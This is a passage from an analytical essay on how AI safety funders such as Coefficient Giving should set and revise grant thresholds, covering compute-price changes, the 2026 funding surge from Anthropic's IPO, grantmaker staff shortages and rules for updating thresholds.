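Delays also cost money when a team is waiting. If a small group's salaries come to $25,000 a month, pausing for six months to save $45,000 on computing means paying $150,000 in salaries. The group would do better to start with the work that needs people and leave the large model runs until the end. Coefficient Giving's argument for spending early, that organisations need time to expand, is weaker for a computing budget than for salaries, because buying more model usage takes minutes and building a team takes months.

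### Re-costing, indexing or ranking again

New applications already reflect today's prices, but the funder's older evidence reflects earlier ones. That evidence includes the past grants that define its threshold, published examples such as the Long-Term Future Fund's, and the later instalments of multi-year grants.

If prices have changed unevenly, it is best to re-cost each of these grants. Most grant budgets list salaries and computing separately, so staff can multiply each line by its own price change, recalculate the good done per dollar and see where the funder's current budget runs out. This would show the difference between the policy group and the experimental group, which an average would hide. The work is tedious but doesn't require anyone to judge the research again.

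Multi-year grants need the same treatment. Suppose a funder promises a project $100,000 a year for model use over three years. If the project needs a fixed level of capability and prices fall 5-fold a year, the work will cost $100,000, then $20,000, then $4,000, for a total of $124,000 rather than the $300,000 promised. If the project tests the newest models and its costs triple every year, it will need $1.3m over the three years. The funder could promise salaries for all three years and set the computing budget annually.

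Indexing the threshold to prices is simpler, since it changes one number instead of dozens. It works when all costs and the budget rise by about the same proportion. The formula then gives a multiplier of 1/c for any value of a. If costs and budget both rise by 20%, a threshold of 8 units per $1m should become 6.7. But if the budget stays the same and returns are logarithmic, the correct threshold is still 8, and a funder that lowers it to 6.7 will approve 20% more spending than it can afford.

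A fund that uses an index should build it from its own grantees' spending, for instance by pricing the work of the same twenty projects every year. The index should also account for those projects switching to newer models. In Zhu's data, an index that followed each model's own price would have fallen 7% a year, while the price of a given capability fell about 40% a year.

Neither correction is enough when AI progress changes what the research achieves. After the results of Chen and colleagues, a funder might value new benchmarks more and manual searches for training methods less. Correcting the budgets would not show this, so the funder has to compare the projects again. Open Philanthropy ranked 18 months of grants during a pause of about seven weeks, so few funders would want to repeat the whole exercise whenever a new model comes out.

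Funders can limit reassessment to projects whose value has probably changed and projects close to the threshold. With a threshold of 8 units per $1m, a project that scored 20 would still pass if its costs doubled, while one that scored 9 would fail if its costs rose by 13%.

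## The growth of AI safety funding in 2026 and the shortage of grantmakers

Reassessing grants takes staff time, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving was limited more by staff than by money. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building had risen from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and it was on track to commit over $1bn in 2026. In August alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. Much more funding may come from Anthropic's shareholders and the foundation that controls OpenAI. A larger budget normally calls for a looser threshold, but a looser threshold lets through more applications, which staff must then investigate.

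### Larger grants and new donors

Most of the grants over $20m that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as the whole portfolio received in 2024. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended over $70m for Redwood Research over two years and $68m for Epoch AI over three, more than double the support Epoch AI received in the previous four years.

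Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*) on 18 November 2026 and began trading on the stock market the next day. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). The table uses the offer price and the record price to value the shares that Anthropic, its employees and its founders have set aside or pledged for charity.

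| Source | At $83 a share | At $122.18 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $103bn | No timetable announced by late November |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66bn | $98bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge | $112bn | $165bn | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The share price's rise from $83 to $122.18 added about $117bn to these totals in two weeks, roughly a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year. The fund may also grow, because Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. If so, the board could first do this at $124.50 a share, just above the record.

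Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the company's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

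Anthropic employees donated shares in August, and the company recorded a $2bn expense to match them, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The company adds one to three shares for each one donated, so the employees' own gifts were probably worth between $0.7bn and $2bn. The money may not have reached any working charity yet, because employees can give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts with no annual payout requirement.

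The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $130bn when the company restructured in 2025, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* in The New Indian Express. Only part of the wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic will go to AI safety. Anthropic has said that its fund might pay people whose jobs AI affects, and its employees may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare.

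### How much of it the field could use

In July 2026, four months before the listing, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) modeled how much new money might reach AI safety. The model starts with the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, then estimates how much they can sell, how much they will pay out each year and what share will go to "strict" AI safety.

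In the model's base case, annual funding rises 16.7-fold, from $0.41bn in 2027 to $6.84bn in 2028. But the field can use only $0.92bn well in 2028, which is 4.2 times the 2025 baseline of $0.22bn. By the end of 2032, about $20bn is unspent. The field can't absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

Coefficient Giving alone committed $351m in 2025, 60% more than the model's baseline for the entire field, and its 2026 commitments exceed the model's figure for usable funding in 2028. Current spending is lower than these commitments because grantees spread large grants over several years. If grantees spend half of each commitment in the year they receive it and half in the next, they spent about $260m in 2025 and will spend about $680m in 2026. The 2025 amount is still above the baseline, and the 2026 amount is almost three-quarters of the model's usable funding for 2028.

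The gap may be partly due to definitions, since Coefficient Giving's total includes security and field-building. But a low baseline also exaggerates the increase. If existing donors already provide $1bn a year, an extra $6.84bn would multiply the field's funding by about 8.

The sudden rise in 2028 is also doubtful. It comes from assuming that both sources become much easier to sell that year, and the headline figure leaves out Anthropic's employees, who can give from spring 2027. An earlier, more gradual rise seems more likely. The eventual total could be larger, because the model values the founders' pool at $78.3bn, while their pledge was worth $112bn at the offer price. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. Its prediction that money will grow faster than the field's ability to use it seems sounder than its figures for either.

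### A price for staff time

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker on those teams would probably direct over $30m in the first year, and plausibly over $100m. If the funder hires one person fewer, he wrote, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

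A threshold per dollar can't handle this situation, because it treats money as the only thing in short supply. Consider two kinds of grant:

| | Cost | Staff time | Good done | Units per $1m | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | $0.2m | 40 hours | 4 units | 20 | 0.1 |
| Grant B | $20m | 80 hours | 160 units | 8 | 2 |

Suppose a funder has 4,000 staff hours a year and can find as many grants of each kind as it wants. With a budget of $20m, it should make 100 grants like A. These would use all the money and hours and do 400 units of good, compared with 160 for a single grant like B.

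If the budget rises to $1bn and the staff stays the same, another year of grants like A still produces 400 units of good and leaves $980m unspent. Fifty grants like B would use all the money and staff hours and produce 8,000 units. The funder should therefore switch from A to B, even though neither has changed. A threshold per dollar can't produce this switch, because A produces 20 units per $1m and B produces 8, so A passes any threshold that B passes.

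The funder needs a price for each scarce resource. It should make a grant if

value > λ × cost + μ × hours

Here λ is the good that another $1m would do, as in Weinstein and Zeckhauser's rule for a single budget, and μ is the good that another hour of staff time would allow. For example, λ might be 10 and μ 0.02 when money is scarce and staff are plentiful, while λ might be 5 and μ 0.5 when there is plenty of money but few staff.

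| | A must exceed | Result for A (4 units) | B must exceed | Result for B (160 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10, μ = 0.02 | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 | Fund | 200 + 1.6 = 201.6 | Reject |
| λ = 5, μ = 0.5 | 1 + 20 = 21 | Reject | 100 + 40 = 140 | Fund |

Dividing μ by λ gives the dollar value of an hour, which is $2,000 in the first row and $100,000 in the second. The second value is extreme, but with λ at 5, A fails whenever an hour is worth more than $15,000.

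Muehlhauser's figures suggest that real prices could be in that range. A grantmaker who directs $30m a year and spends 1,500 hours investigating grants moves $20,000 an hour, compared with $5,000 for an hour spent on A. If those grants do twice as much good as the money would otherwise have done, each hour of the grantmaker's time is worth $20,000.

### Quicker reviews and closed calls for proposals

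B costs 100 times as much as A but takes only twice as long to investigate. When grantmakers' time is scarce, this favours large grants. It also favours long ones, since Epoch AI's three-year renewal needs one full investigation instead of three. A long grant is risky if the funder expects a stricter threshold later, but with new donors on the way, the threshold will probably be looser when the later instalments are due.

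A funder can also reduce the hours that each grant takes. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10m for him to start an institute for AI safety research. Quicker reviews can also help small grants pass the threshold. If A took 5 hours instead of 40, it would pass even at the high price of staff time, because it would need to do only 3.5 units of good.

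λ and μ can also be used to decide how thorough a review should be. Suppose another 40 hours would reveal whether a $20m grant is worthless. With λ at 5 and μ at 0.5, the hours are worth 20 units and avoiding a worthless grant saves 100, so the extra review is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that the grant is worthless. With λ at 10 and μ at 0.02, it is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.4%. A funder that used to check every grant this thoroughly may therefore be right to stop when λ falls and μ rises, even if it makes more mistakes.

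Open calls take many hours because staff also read the applications they reject. If each application takes 10 hours and one in ten succeeds, staff spend 100 hours per grant. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals and used the time to look for gaps in the field, find founders for organisations that would fill them, and help the founders set those organisations up. lukeprog says this work takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications or renewals.

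That choice makes sense only if the new organisations are exceptionally good. Suppose creating one takes 400 hours and a grant of $5m. With λ at 5 and μ at 0.5, it must do more than 25 + 200 = 225 units of good, or 45 per $1m. Coefficient Giving expects such results because there are still important gaps that nobody has sent a good application to fill. A commenter called Buhl, who has some experience of helping to start organisations, was less optimistic. Buhl found it hard to pass on a vision to a founder, and to find a talented one who wasn't already doing something equally useful.

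Funders can also save staff time by giving money to a funder that has more of it. If Coefficient Giving spent 80 hours on one $20m grant to a smaller fund, and that fund made 100 grants like A, the money would do 400 units of good instead of B's 160, but the smaller fund would need to spend 4,000 hours of its own. The Transformative AI Fund, which plans to make mostly small grants, might suit this role if it can find the staff. Another commenter suggested using part-time outside reviewers, which would help in a similar way, though many AI specialists have ties to the organisations they would have to judge.

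### Doubts about the shortage

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned whether Coefficient Giving really had too few grantmakers. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each put another $10m to good use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it.

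lukeprog gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to reach the funder's current threshold.
- Coefficient Giving funded it recently and can't afford to check every few months whether it could use more.
- It is waiting for a review that staff have no time to do.

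In the last two cases, the grant may pass the per-dollar test and fail only because staff hours are scarce. A queue is a poor way to ration those hours unless staff sort it by how much good they expect each hour to produce. A quick $10m top-up for an organisation they already know could then move ahead of a full review of a new one.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 worked full-time on grants, or 28 for each grantmaker. He thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially since many grants are renewals and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate of 1,400 was probably too low, and that the useful comparison is with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced,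 and argued that if there is more money than good projects, some grantmakers should work on AI safety themselves.

A person should become a grantmaker if their extra hours of grantmaking, valued at μ, would do more good than their work in research or policy. The ratio of people to grantmakers isn't enough to determine this. The condition could be true at 28 people per grantmaker and false at 100, depending on how much money is waiting and how good the unexamined projects are.

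Funders can't quickly turn money into staff hours. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. It has hired successful grantmakers straight from university, but it needs experienced managers before it can take on many more. Alexander pointed out that thousands of capable people have answered similar appeals and been turned down. Coefficient Giving is therefore short of people it trusts to direct tens of millions of dollars, which may be partly because of how strictly it selects them.

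### Spending now or later

A funder can save money for next year, but not this year's staff hours. Suppose a saved dollar grows by a factor G in a year. If today's marginal grant does λ₀ units of good per dollar and next year's is expected to do λ₁, the funder should be indifferent between them when

λ₀ = G × λ₁

If today's threshold is 8 and G is 1.05, spending a dollar now and saving it are equally good when next year's threshold is about 7.6. If G is 2, they are equally good when it is 4. So a funder that divides its money well between years should expect its threshold to fall by about 5% a year in the first case and to halve each year in the second. If it expects the threshold to stay at 8 while its investments grow 5%, a saved dollar will produce 8.4 units. It should then spend less now, which raises today's threshold.

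A funder can use this rule to test Coefficient Giving's case for spending before new donors arrive. At 5% a year, a saved dollar grows by about 10% over two years, so spending now is better if the threshold loosens by more than about 9%. At G = 2, the threshold would have to loosen by more than 75%.

The threshold loosens only if funding grows faster than the supply of good projects. Open Philanthropy once estimated that its own supply of these was growing by around 50% a year, or 2.25-fold over two years. With logarithmic returns, if the field's funding only doubles in that time, the threshold becomes about an eighth stricter, and saving money is better than spending it now even at a 5% annual return. If funding grows eightfold, the threshold falls to 28% of its present level, and a saved dollar would have to grow by almost 90% a year to do as much good as a dollar spent now.

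A dollar saved until a surplus arrives may also go unspent for much longer than two years. In the inflow model, the field has more money than it can use from 2028 to 2032, so an extra dollar in 2028 would only add to the backlog. A saver should therefore compare today's grants with those of 2033 or later, and allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. If there is a 10% chance each year that the money will come too late to matter, a 5% investment return does not make up for that risk, even if the threshold stays constant.

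The case for investing first is that some assets have grown very fast. Anthropic's share price, adjusted for a later split, was $14.10 in September 2025. Its board valued the shares at $71.43 a year later, according to Protos, so G was about 5. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety almost tripled between 2025 and 2026. With logarithmic returns and no new projects, that increase would have cut the threshold to about 35% of its old level. Ignoring taxes, a donor who held Anthropic shares for that year could therefore have done roughly 1.8 times as much good by waiting.

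But that was one of the best investments anyone could have held, and a donor can't expect to repeat it from a market value of over $1.6 trillion. There is also a problem with averages. New AI safety donors will be richest when Anthropic's shares do well, and that is when an extra dollar will do least. Suppose today's threshold is 10, and next year brings one of two equally likely outcomes:

| | Growth of the shares (G) | Threshold next year | Good done by a saved dollar |
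|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does well | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic does badly | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 1.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A saved dollar does 7.5 units of good on average, so the donor should spend now. Multiplying the average growth by the average threshold gives 13.1, which wrongly suggests waiting. Even an investment that always grows 7% would do better than the shares, at 1.07 times the average threshold of 7.5, or 8.0, because it keeps its value in the bad outcome, when money is scarce.

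Anthropic's employees can't act on most of this until their lock-ups end, so existing donors are in the best position to pay for growth before the new money arrives. But some of them are exposed to the same risk. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025.

### Weaker judgement

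Julian Hazell, who has helped Coefficient Giving hire grantmakers, thinks that investigations in the field are less rigorous than they were a year earlier. Less rigor can be the right response when grantmakers are short of time, but it also makes their estimates less reliable, so a funder should trust them less. Suppose grants of some kind do 4 units of good per $1m on average, and a grantmaker estimates that one of them would do 10. After a careful review, the funder might give the estimate and the average equal weight, and expect 7. After a quick one, it might give the estimate only a quarter of the weight, and expect 5.5. If the threshold is 6, the funder should approve the grant only after the careful review.

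A funder that loosens its threshold and shortens its reviews at the same time will therefore accept weaker grants than the new threshold implies, unless it makes this correction. However, the correction favours organisations that staff already know, since a long record can replace some of the missing investigation. This disadvantages new groups with unusual plans, which need more review time.

Some grants also do harm. A commenter on lukeprog's post argued for care by citing the funder's past grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight. If a bad $20m grant would also do 200 units of damage, another 40 hours of review is justified once the chance of failure reaches about 7%, rather than 20%. Quick reviews are less risky for a research team's computing budget than for an organisation that might speed up dangerous AI development or discredit others in the field.

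### Work that new donors may avoid

New money won't loosen the threshold equally for all kinds of work. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, although the company itself gave $40m in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so Anthropic keeps control of its decisions. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that charities tend to change their programmes to suit the available funding, which can hurt other causes.

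Suppose the threshold today is 10 units of good per dollar for both technical research and political advocacy, and new donors are expected to loosen it to 4 for technical research by next year but leave it at 10 for advocacy. A funder that can support only technical research should spend now, because a dollar saved at a 5% return will do just 4.2 units of good next year. A funder that can also support advocacy could do 10.5 units with that dollar next year, so the new donors give it no reason to spend sooner. But if many funders save their money for advocacy, they will loosen that threshold too.

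Some grantees also care where their money comes from. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models may not want to depend on Anthropic's shareholders, just as some organisations already want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. For such a group, independent money could remain scarce after 2028 even if the field has billions of dollars it can't use.

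## Fixed, scheduled and triggered updates compared

NICE kept the same threshold for 22 years, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a new cutoff in every round. The table compares the seven cases so far. "Held fixed" means what people kept using while other things changed.

| Case | Held fixed | What moved | What set off the revision | Who decided | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
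| NICE | £20,000–£30,000 per QALY | Prices, NHS budget, treatments, evidence | A trade deal | Ministers | 22 years, then four months' notice |
| GiveWell and Coefficient Giving | GiveWell's benchmark value | Funding forecasts, assets, projects | New forecasts of future giving | Each funder | Six to seven months for the latest changes |
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety | Its ranking of past grants | Assets, other funders, projects | The collapse of FTX | Karnofsky and team heads | About seven weeks |
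| Price of a basis point | Copied figures from 2021 | Risk estimates, donors' wealth | New estimates by individuals | Nobody in particular | Almost five years |
| Long-Term Future Fund; Survival and Flourishing Fund | A scoring scale; an algorithm | Donations, applications | A shortage of money; each new round | Fund managers; evaluators and Tallinn | Nine months for two increases; six to eight months per round |
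| Costs of AI safety work | Budgets in older grants | Computing prices, pay, automation | No set trigger | Each funder | Some prices fall tenfold in a year |
| Growth in 2026 | Staff hours | Money available and expected | More money than staff could place | Coefficient Giving | Commitments almost tripled in a year |

NICE changed its threshold only in response to a trade dispute, and Open Philanthropy re-ranked its grants only in response to a bankruptcy, although both had earlier reasons to reconsider. To avoid waiting for a crisis, a funder can revise its threshold on fixed dates, or whenever the threshold is too far from the budget-clearing level.

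### Six years under different rules

Suppose the budget-clearing threshold, in units of good per $1m, is 10, 11, 12, 15, 14 and 7 in six successive years. It rises at first because good projects multiply, then falls because new donors arrive. The table shows how several update rules would set the funder's threshold, starting from 10.

| Rule | Thresholds used | Miss in each year | Average miss | Changes |
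|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Every year, current information | 10, 11, 12, 15, 14, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Every second year, current information | 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14 | 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 7 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Only when more than 25% off, current information | 10, 10, 10, 15, 15, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every year, year-old information | 10, 10, 11, 12, 15, 14 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 7 | 2.17 | 4 |
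| Only when more than 25% off, year-old information | 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 1, 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

The 25% rule measures the gap as a share of the threshold in use. In the third year the right level is 12, which is 20% above the threshold of 10, so the funder does nothing. In the fourth year it is 15, which is 50% above, so the funder raises the threshold to 15. The later drop to 14 is too small to trigger an update, but the drop to 7 triggers a second one.

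Updating every second year also changes the threshold twice, but it misses the right level by almost three times as much as the 25% rule because its updates fall just before large changes in that level. The 25% rule does better only because someone checks the right level every year.

On this path, fresh information matters more than the choice between yearly updating and the 25% rule. Year-old information adds 2.17 to the average miss under either rule. Using the 25% rule instead of yearly updating adds 0.67, whether the information is fresh or old. With year-old information, the 25% rule does worse than never changing the threshold.

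Much of this comes from the final year, when the right level halves. Over the first five years, old information adds 1.2 to the average miss under yearly updating and 1.0 under the 25% rule. Choosing the 25% rule over yearly updating adds 0.8 with current information and 0.6 with old information. Old information still adds more than the choice of rule, but the difference is small and might disappear in a field where costs and budgets change more slowly.

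The 25% rule also provides less stability than the count of changes suggests. The threshold moves by 1, 1, 3, 1 and 7 under yearly updating and by 5 and then 8 under the 25% rule, a total of 13 in both cases. A grantee that scores 11.5 loses its eligibility once and regains it once under either rule. The 25% rule saves the funder three announcements and gives that grantee one more year, but it can't protect grantees from a real change that lasts.

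### How large a gap is worth closing

Revising a threshold takes staff time, so some errors in the current figure are too small to be worth correcting. Open Philanthropy needed weeks to re-rank its grants, and Karnofsky still called the exercise "very messy".

Suppose the right threshold is 10 units per $1m, and each extra $5m of spending lowers the value of the next $1m by one unit. If the funder's threshold is 12, it leaves $10m of grants unfunded. Those grants would have produced 11 units per $1m on average, against 10 for the best alternative use of the money, so the funder loses 10 units, worth $1m at the right threshold. If its threshold is 14, it leaves out $20m of grants that are better than the alternative by 2 units per $1m on average. It then loses 40 units, worth $4m, so doubling the gap between its threshold and the right one quadruples the loss.

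If a revision costs $1m in staff time and disruption, closing a gap of 1 for a single year isn't worth the cost, closing a gap of 2 breaks even, and closing a gap of 4 is clearly worthwhile. A smaller gap can justify a revision if it is likely to last longer. A threshold that is too loose can do more damage than this calculation implies, because the money may run out before the best applicants arrive.

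Counting losses this way also changes the ranking of the rules, because large misses now weigh more. The average squared miss is 9.2 for the fixed threshold and 10.2 for yearly updating on old information. Updating every year with last year's figures is therefore slightly worse than never updating, mainly because the threshold is still at 14 when the right level is 7.

Economists have studied the same problem in shops and factories, where changing prices is costly. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, modelled a firm that pays once to find out what its best price is and again if it changes the price. Its losses rise with the square of the gap between the two. The best policy combines a schedule with a trigger. The firm reviews its price from time to time, changes it only if the gap is outside a certain band, and otherwise uses the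 gap to decide when to look again:

time to next review = T − (gap / σ)²

T is the wait after a price change, in years, and σ measures how much the best price typically moves in a year. For a funder, the first cost is the work of estimating the budget-clearing threshold, and the second is the disruption of changing the threshold in use. Suppose T is one year and σ is 30%. A funder that finds a gap of 10% and keeps its threshold should check again after about 11 months. With a gap of 20%, it should check again in under seven months, because the threshold is more likely to leave the band soon.

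In this model, a firm whose best price becomes twice as volatile should review its price about twice as often. A review interval that suited a funder when its budget grew slowly and predictably is therefore too long when a rise in one company's share price can add billions to that budget. If reviewing and changing the price both become four times as expensive, the firm should review it half as often.

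The model also covers a target that drifts in a known direction. The firm should then aim ahead of the current target by roughly the drift expected over half the time until its next change. Suppose a funder's right threshold is 10 now and is expected to fall by 2 a year as new donors arrive. If the funder plans to revise its threshold in two years, it should set it at 8 now, the average over the period.

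In surveys collected by Alvarez and colleagues, the median euro-area firm reviewed its prices 2.7 times a year and changed them once, though the surveys measured both frequencies imprecisely. *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and During Inflation Surges* (Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues, 2025) used data on Belgian manufacturers from 1999 to 2023 to compare each firm's price with the price that would have been best for it. Firms were more likely to change a price when the gap was wide. Before the pandemic, gaps were mostly small and firms changed their prices at a steady rate, as if they followed a calendar. When costs surged from 2021, they changed prices much more often. A model with a constant rate of price changes explained inflation well in normal times, but only about two-thirds of it during the surge.

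This suggests that scheduled updates are enough in stable years, but that a funder also needs a trigger for volatile ones. The comparison with firms is imperfect, because a firm that sets the wrong price loses its own money and so has a reason to check. When a funder sets the wrong threshold, most of the loss falls on the people its grants would have helped, who cannot demand a review. A funder may therefore need a fixed review date more than a firm does.

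The width of the band can greatly affect how often the threshold changes. GiveWell's threshold went from 8x to about 6x, then to 10x, back to 8x and down to 6x again. None of these levels is more than 25% away from 8x, so a 25% band would have avoided all four changes and kept the threshold at 8x from 2021 to 2026. A 20% band would have avoided only one. But in July 2022 GiveWell expected to run short of money for grants at 10x, and a threshold of 8x would have made that more likely. For Coefficient Giving, either band would have skipped only the small step from 2,100x to 2,000x.

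### Rules against discretion

The comparison so far has assumed that the funder's actions don't affect the right threshold. In reality, grantees, applicants and other donors act on what they expect the funder to do next. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why, when people act on such expectations, making the best decision at each moment can be a bad policy.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. With patents, once someone has invented a product, it would be most efficient to let everyone copy it, but if the government allowed this, people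 would invent less.

Grantmakers face both problems. Suppose a funder says it won't rescue organisations that fall below its threshold, and then one that has just hired ten people does. Closing it would waste everything the funder has spent on it so far, so a rescue grant may be the best use of that year's money. But if organisations expect rescues, they will hire before they have secure funding, and the funder will face the same choice again. The patent problem arises when someone leaves a good job to start a project because a funder has promised three years' support. Once that person has resigned, the funder would lose little at first by dropping the project for a slightly better one, but the next founder would be harder to persuade.

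Frequent re-estimation can also make policy results less stable. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that kept re-estimating how firms invest and reset a tax credit to match each new estimate. In one case, the first two rounds improved the results, but they got worse after the third, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the swings grew with every round. A funder can cause similar instability if it sets its threshold by forecasting other donors' gifts and those donors respond to the forecast. Some donors may have responded this way when GiveWell announced a surplus in 2021.

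This is a strong argument for committing in advance, but not necessarily to a fixed number. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to compare rules and choose one that works well, and the rules that performed best in their simulations responded to conditions. They also wanted rules simple enough for everyone to notice when a government broke them. "We review the threshold every October and move it if it is more than 25% off" meets that standard. Applicants would know when the threshold might change and what would change it, though not what next year's threshold will be. GiveWell's published aim of funding everything it finds above its threshold works similarly.

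Kydland and Prescott favoured fixed policies while nobody understands the economy well enough to do better. Similarly, in the six-year example, the fixed threshold beats the 25% rule when information is a year old. A funder that can't estimate its budget-clearing threshold within a reasonable time may do better to leave its current threshold alone and work on getting the estimate sooner.

They also suggested that lawmakers make new rules take effect only after two years. If the funder in the example updated its threshold every year but waited two years to apply each change, it would miss the right level by 2.83 on average. That is a large error to accept for predictability when the right level can halve in a year. Their proposal allowed exceptions for emergencies, which a funder could define narrowly, for instance as the loss of a donor that provides more than a fifth of the field's money.

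Lobbying is another reason to prefer a rule. People have good reason to campaign against a threshold if officials can change it at will, but little reason if nobody expects it to move. The ABPI campaigned for a higher NICE threshold, and ministers raised it. Under the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*, NICE no longer has to consult on changes to its methods that result from a minister's direction on the threshold. In its response, the government acknowledges concerns about political interference, but with fewer consultations, people outside government and industry have fewer chances to object.

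If a funder publishes a formula for setting the threshold, lobbyists have to argue about the formula's inputs. They will still lobby, because choices such as whether to index to prices or to the NHS budget would matter as much as the threshold does now. But a funder can settle the inputs before anyone knows whom they will favour, which is harder to do with the threshold itself.

AI safety funders face less organised pressure, though their grantmakers often know the applicants personally. Grantmakers can explain a rejection to a friend more easily if they can say that the threshold won't change before October.

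### Notice and existing grants

The most practical argument for a stable threshold is that people plan around it. An organisation that expects to meet the threshold next year can sign a lease and hire for two years, while a researcher with three months of funding has to spend part of that time looking for another job. If Coefficient Giving's and GiveWell's thresholds move apart again, Coefficient Giving could provide far more or far less of the money for GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient Giving thinks recent volatility has made such a change more likely. The charities that depend on this money have little influence over either threshold.

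The obvious remedy, giving notice, has the same effect as using old information. If a funder announces a change this year and applies it next year, its threshold is always a year out of date. In the six-year example, yearly updating with a year's notice misses the right level by an average of 2.17, even if the funder knows that level exactly. If notice covers only renewals, and renewals are half of spending, the average miss falls to 1.08 because new applications face the current threshold.

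Advance notice can also change when people apply. NICE gave four months' notice of its higher threshold range and paused borderline cases in the meantime. *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* reports that the share of appraisals ending in a recommendation fell from 33.0% in 2025 to 23.3% after the announcement, then rose to 42.3% once the new range applied. The share that ended because the company made no submission rose from 24.2% to 26.7%, then fell to 19.2%. (NICE's own recommendation rate is much higher, at 91%, probably because it leaves out abandoned appraisals and counts restricted recommendations.) The pattern suggests that some companies waited for the new range despite the pause. However, the samples are small, and the pause itself would have shifted some recommendations from one period to the next.

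Announcing a stricter threshold in advance has the opposite effect. If a funder announces that it will raise its threshold from 10 to 15 in a year's time, everyone with a project between 10 and 15 has a reason to apply now, and the funder may spend next year's money on them. Open Philanthropy avoided such a rush by pausing most new commitments before it had chosen a new threshold. So a funder should apply any new threshold to new applications immediately, even a looser one, because notice of a looser threshold only makes people wait. If the new threshold is stricter, the funder should give notice to organisations that already depend on its money.

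If a funder honours its existing grants when its budget falls, the whole cut falls on new grants. Suppose a funder spends $100m a year and has promised $60m to existing grantees. If its budget falls to $80m, the money for new grants drops from $40m to $20m. With logarithmic returns, the threshold for new grants has to double, but it would rise by only 25% if the funder spread the cut evenly. The funder will then reject some strong new projects while it continues to fund much weaker existing ones.

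The funder can limit this by promising less. It might commit to two years of salaries and a six-month exit grant, instead of four years of full support. A grantee receiving $1m a year would then know it has at least $500,000 to wind down or find other donors. This gives the grantee less security than a four-year grant, but the funder can keep the promise in a bad year. Organisations also have less reason to expect a rescue, provided the funder doesn't extend the six months whenever someone asks.

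Decisions from different years can be compared as long as the unit stays fixed, even if the threshold moves, so comparability is not a reason to fix the threshold. GiveWell kept its scale when it redefined its benchmark, so a programme that scored 7x in 2023 and missed the 10x threshold would now pass the 6x threshold if its estimate still holds. A funder that records the score of every rejected application can return to those applications when its threshold falls. If it falls from 10 to 7, staff can start with the projects that scored between 7 and 10 and check whether their costs and plans have changed. They would find good grants faster than with a new call for proposals, and would not have to rank everything again.

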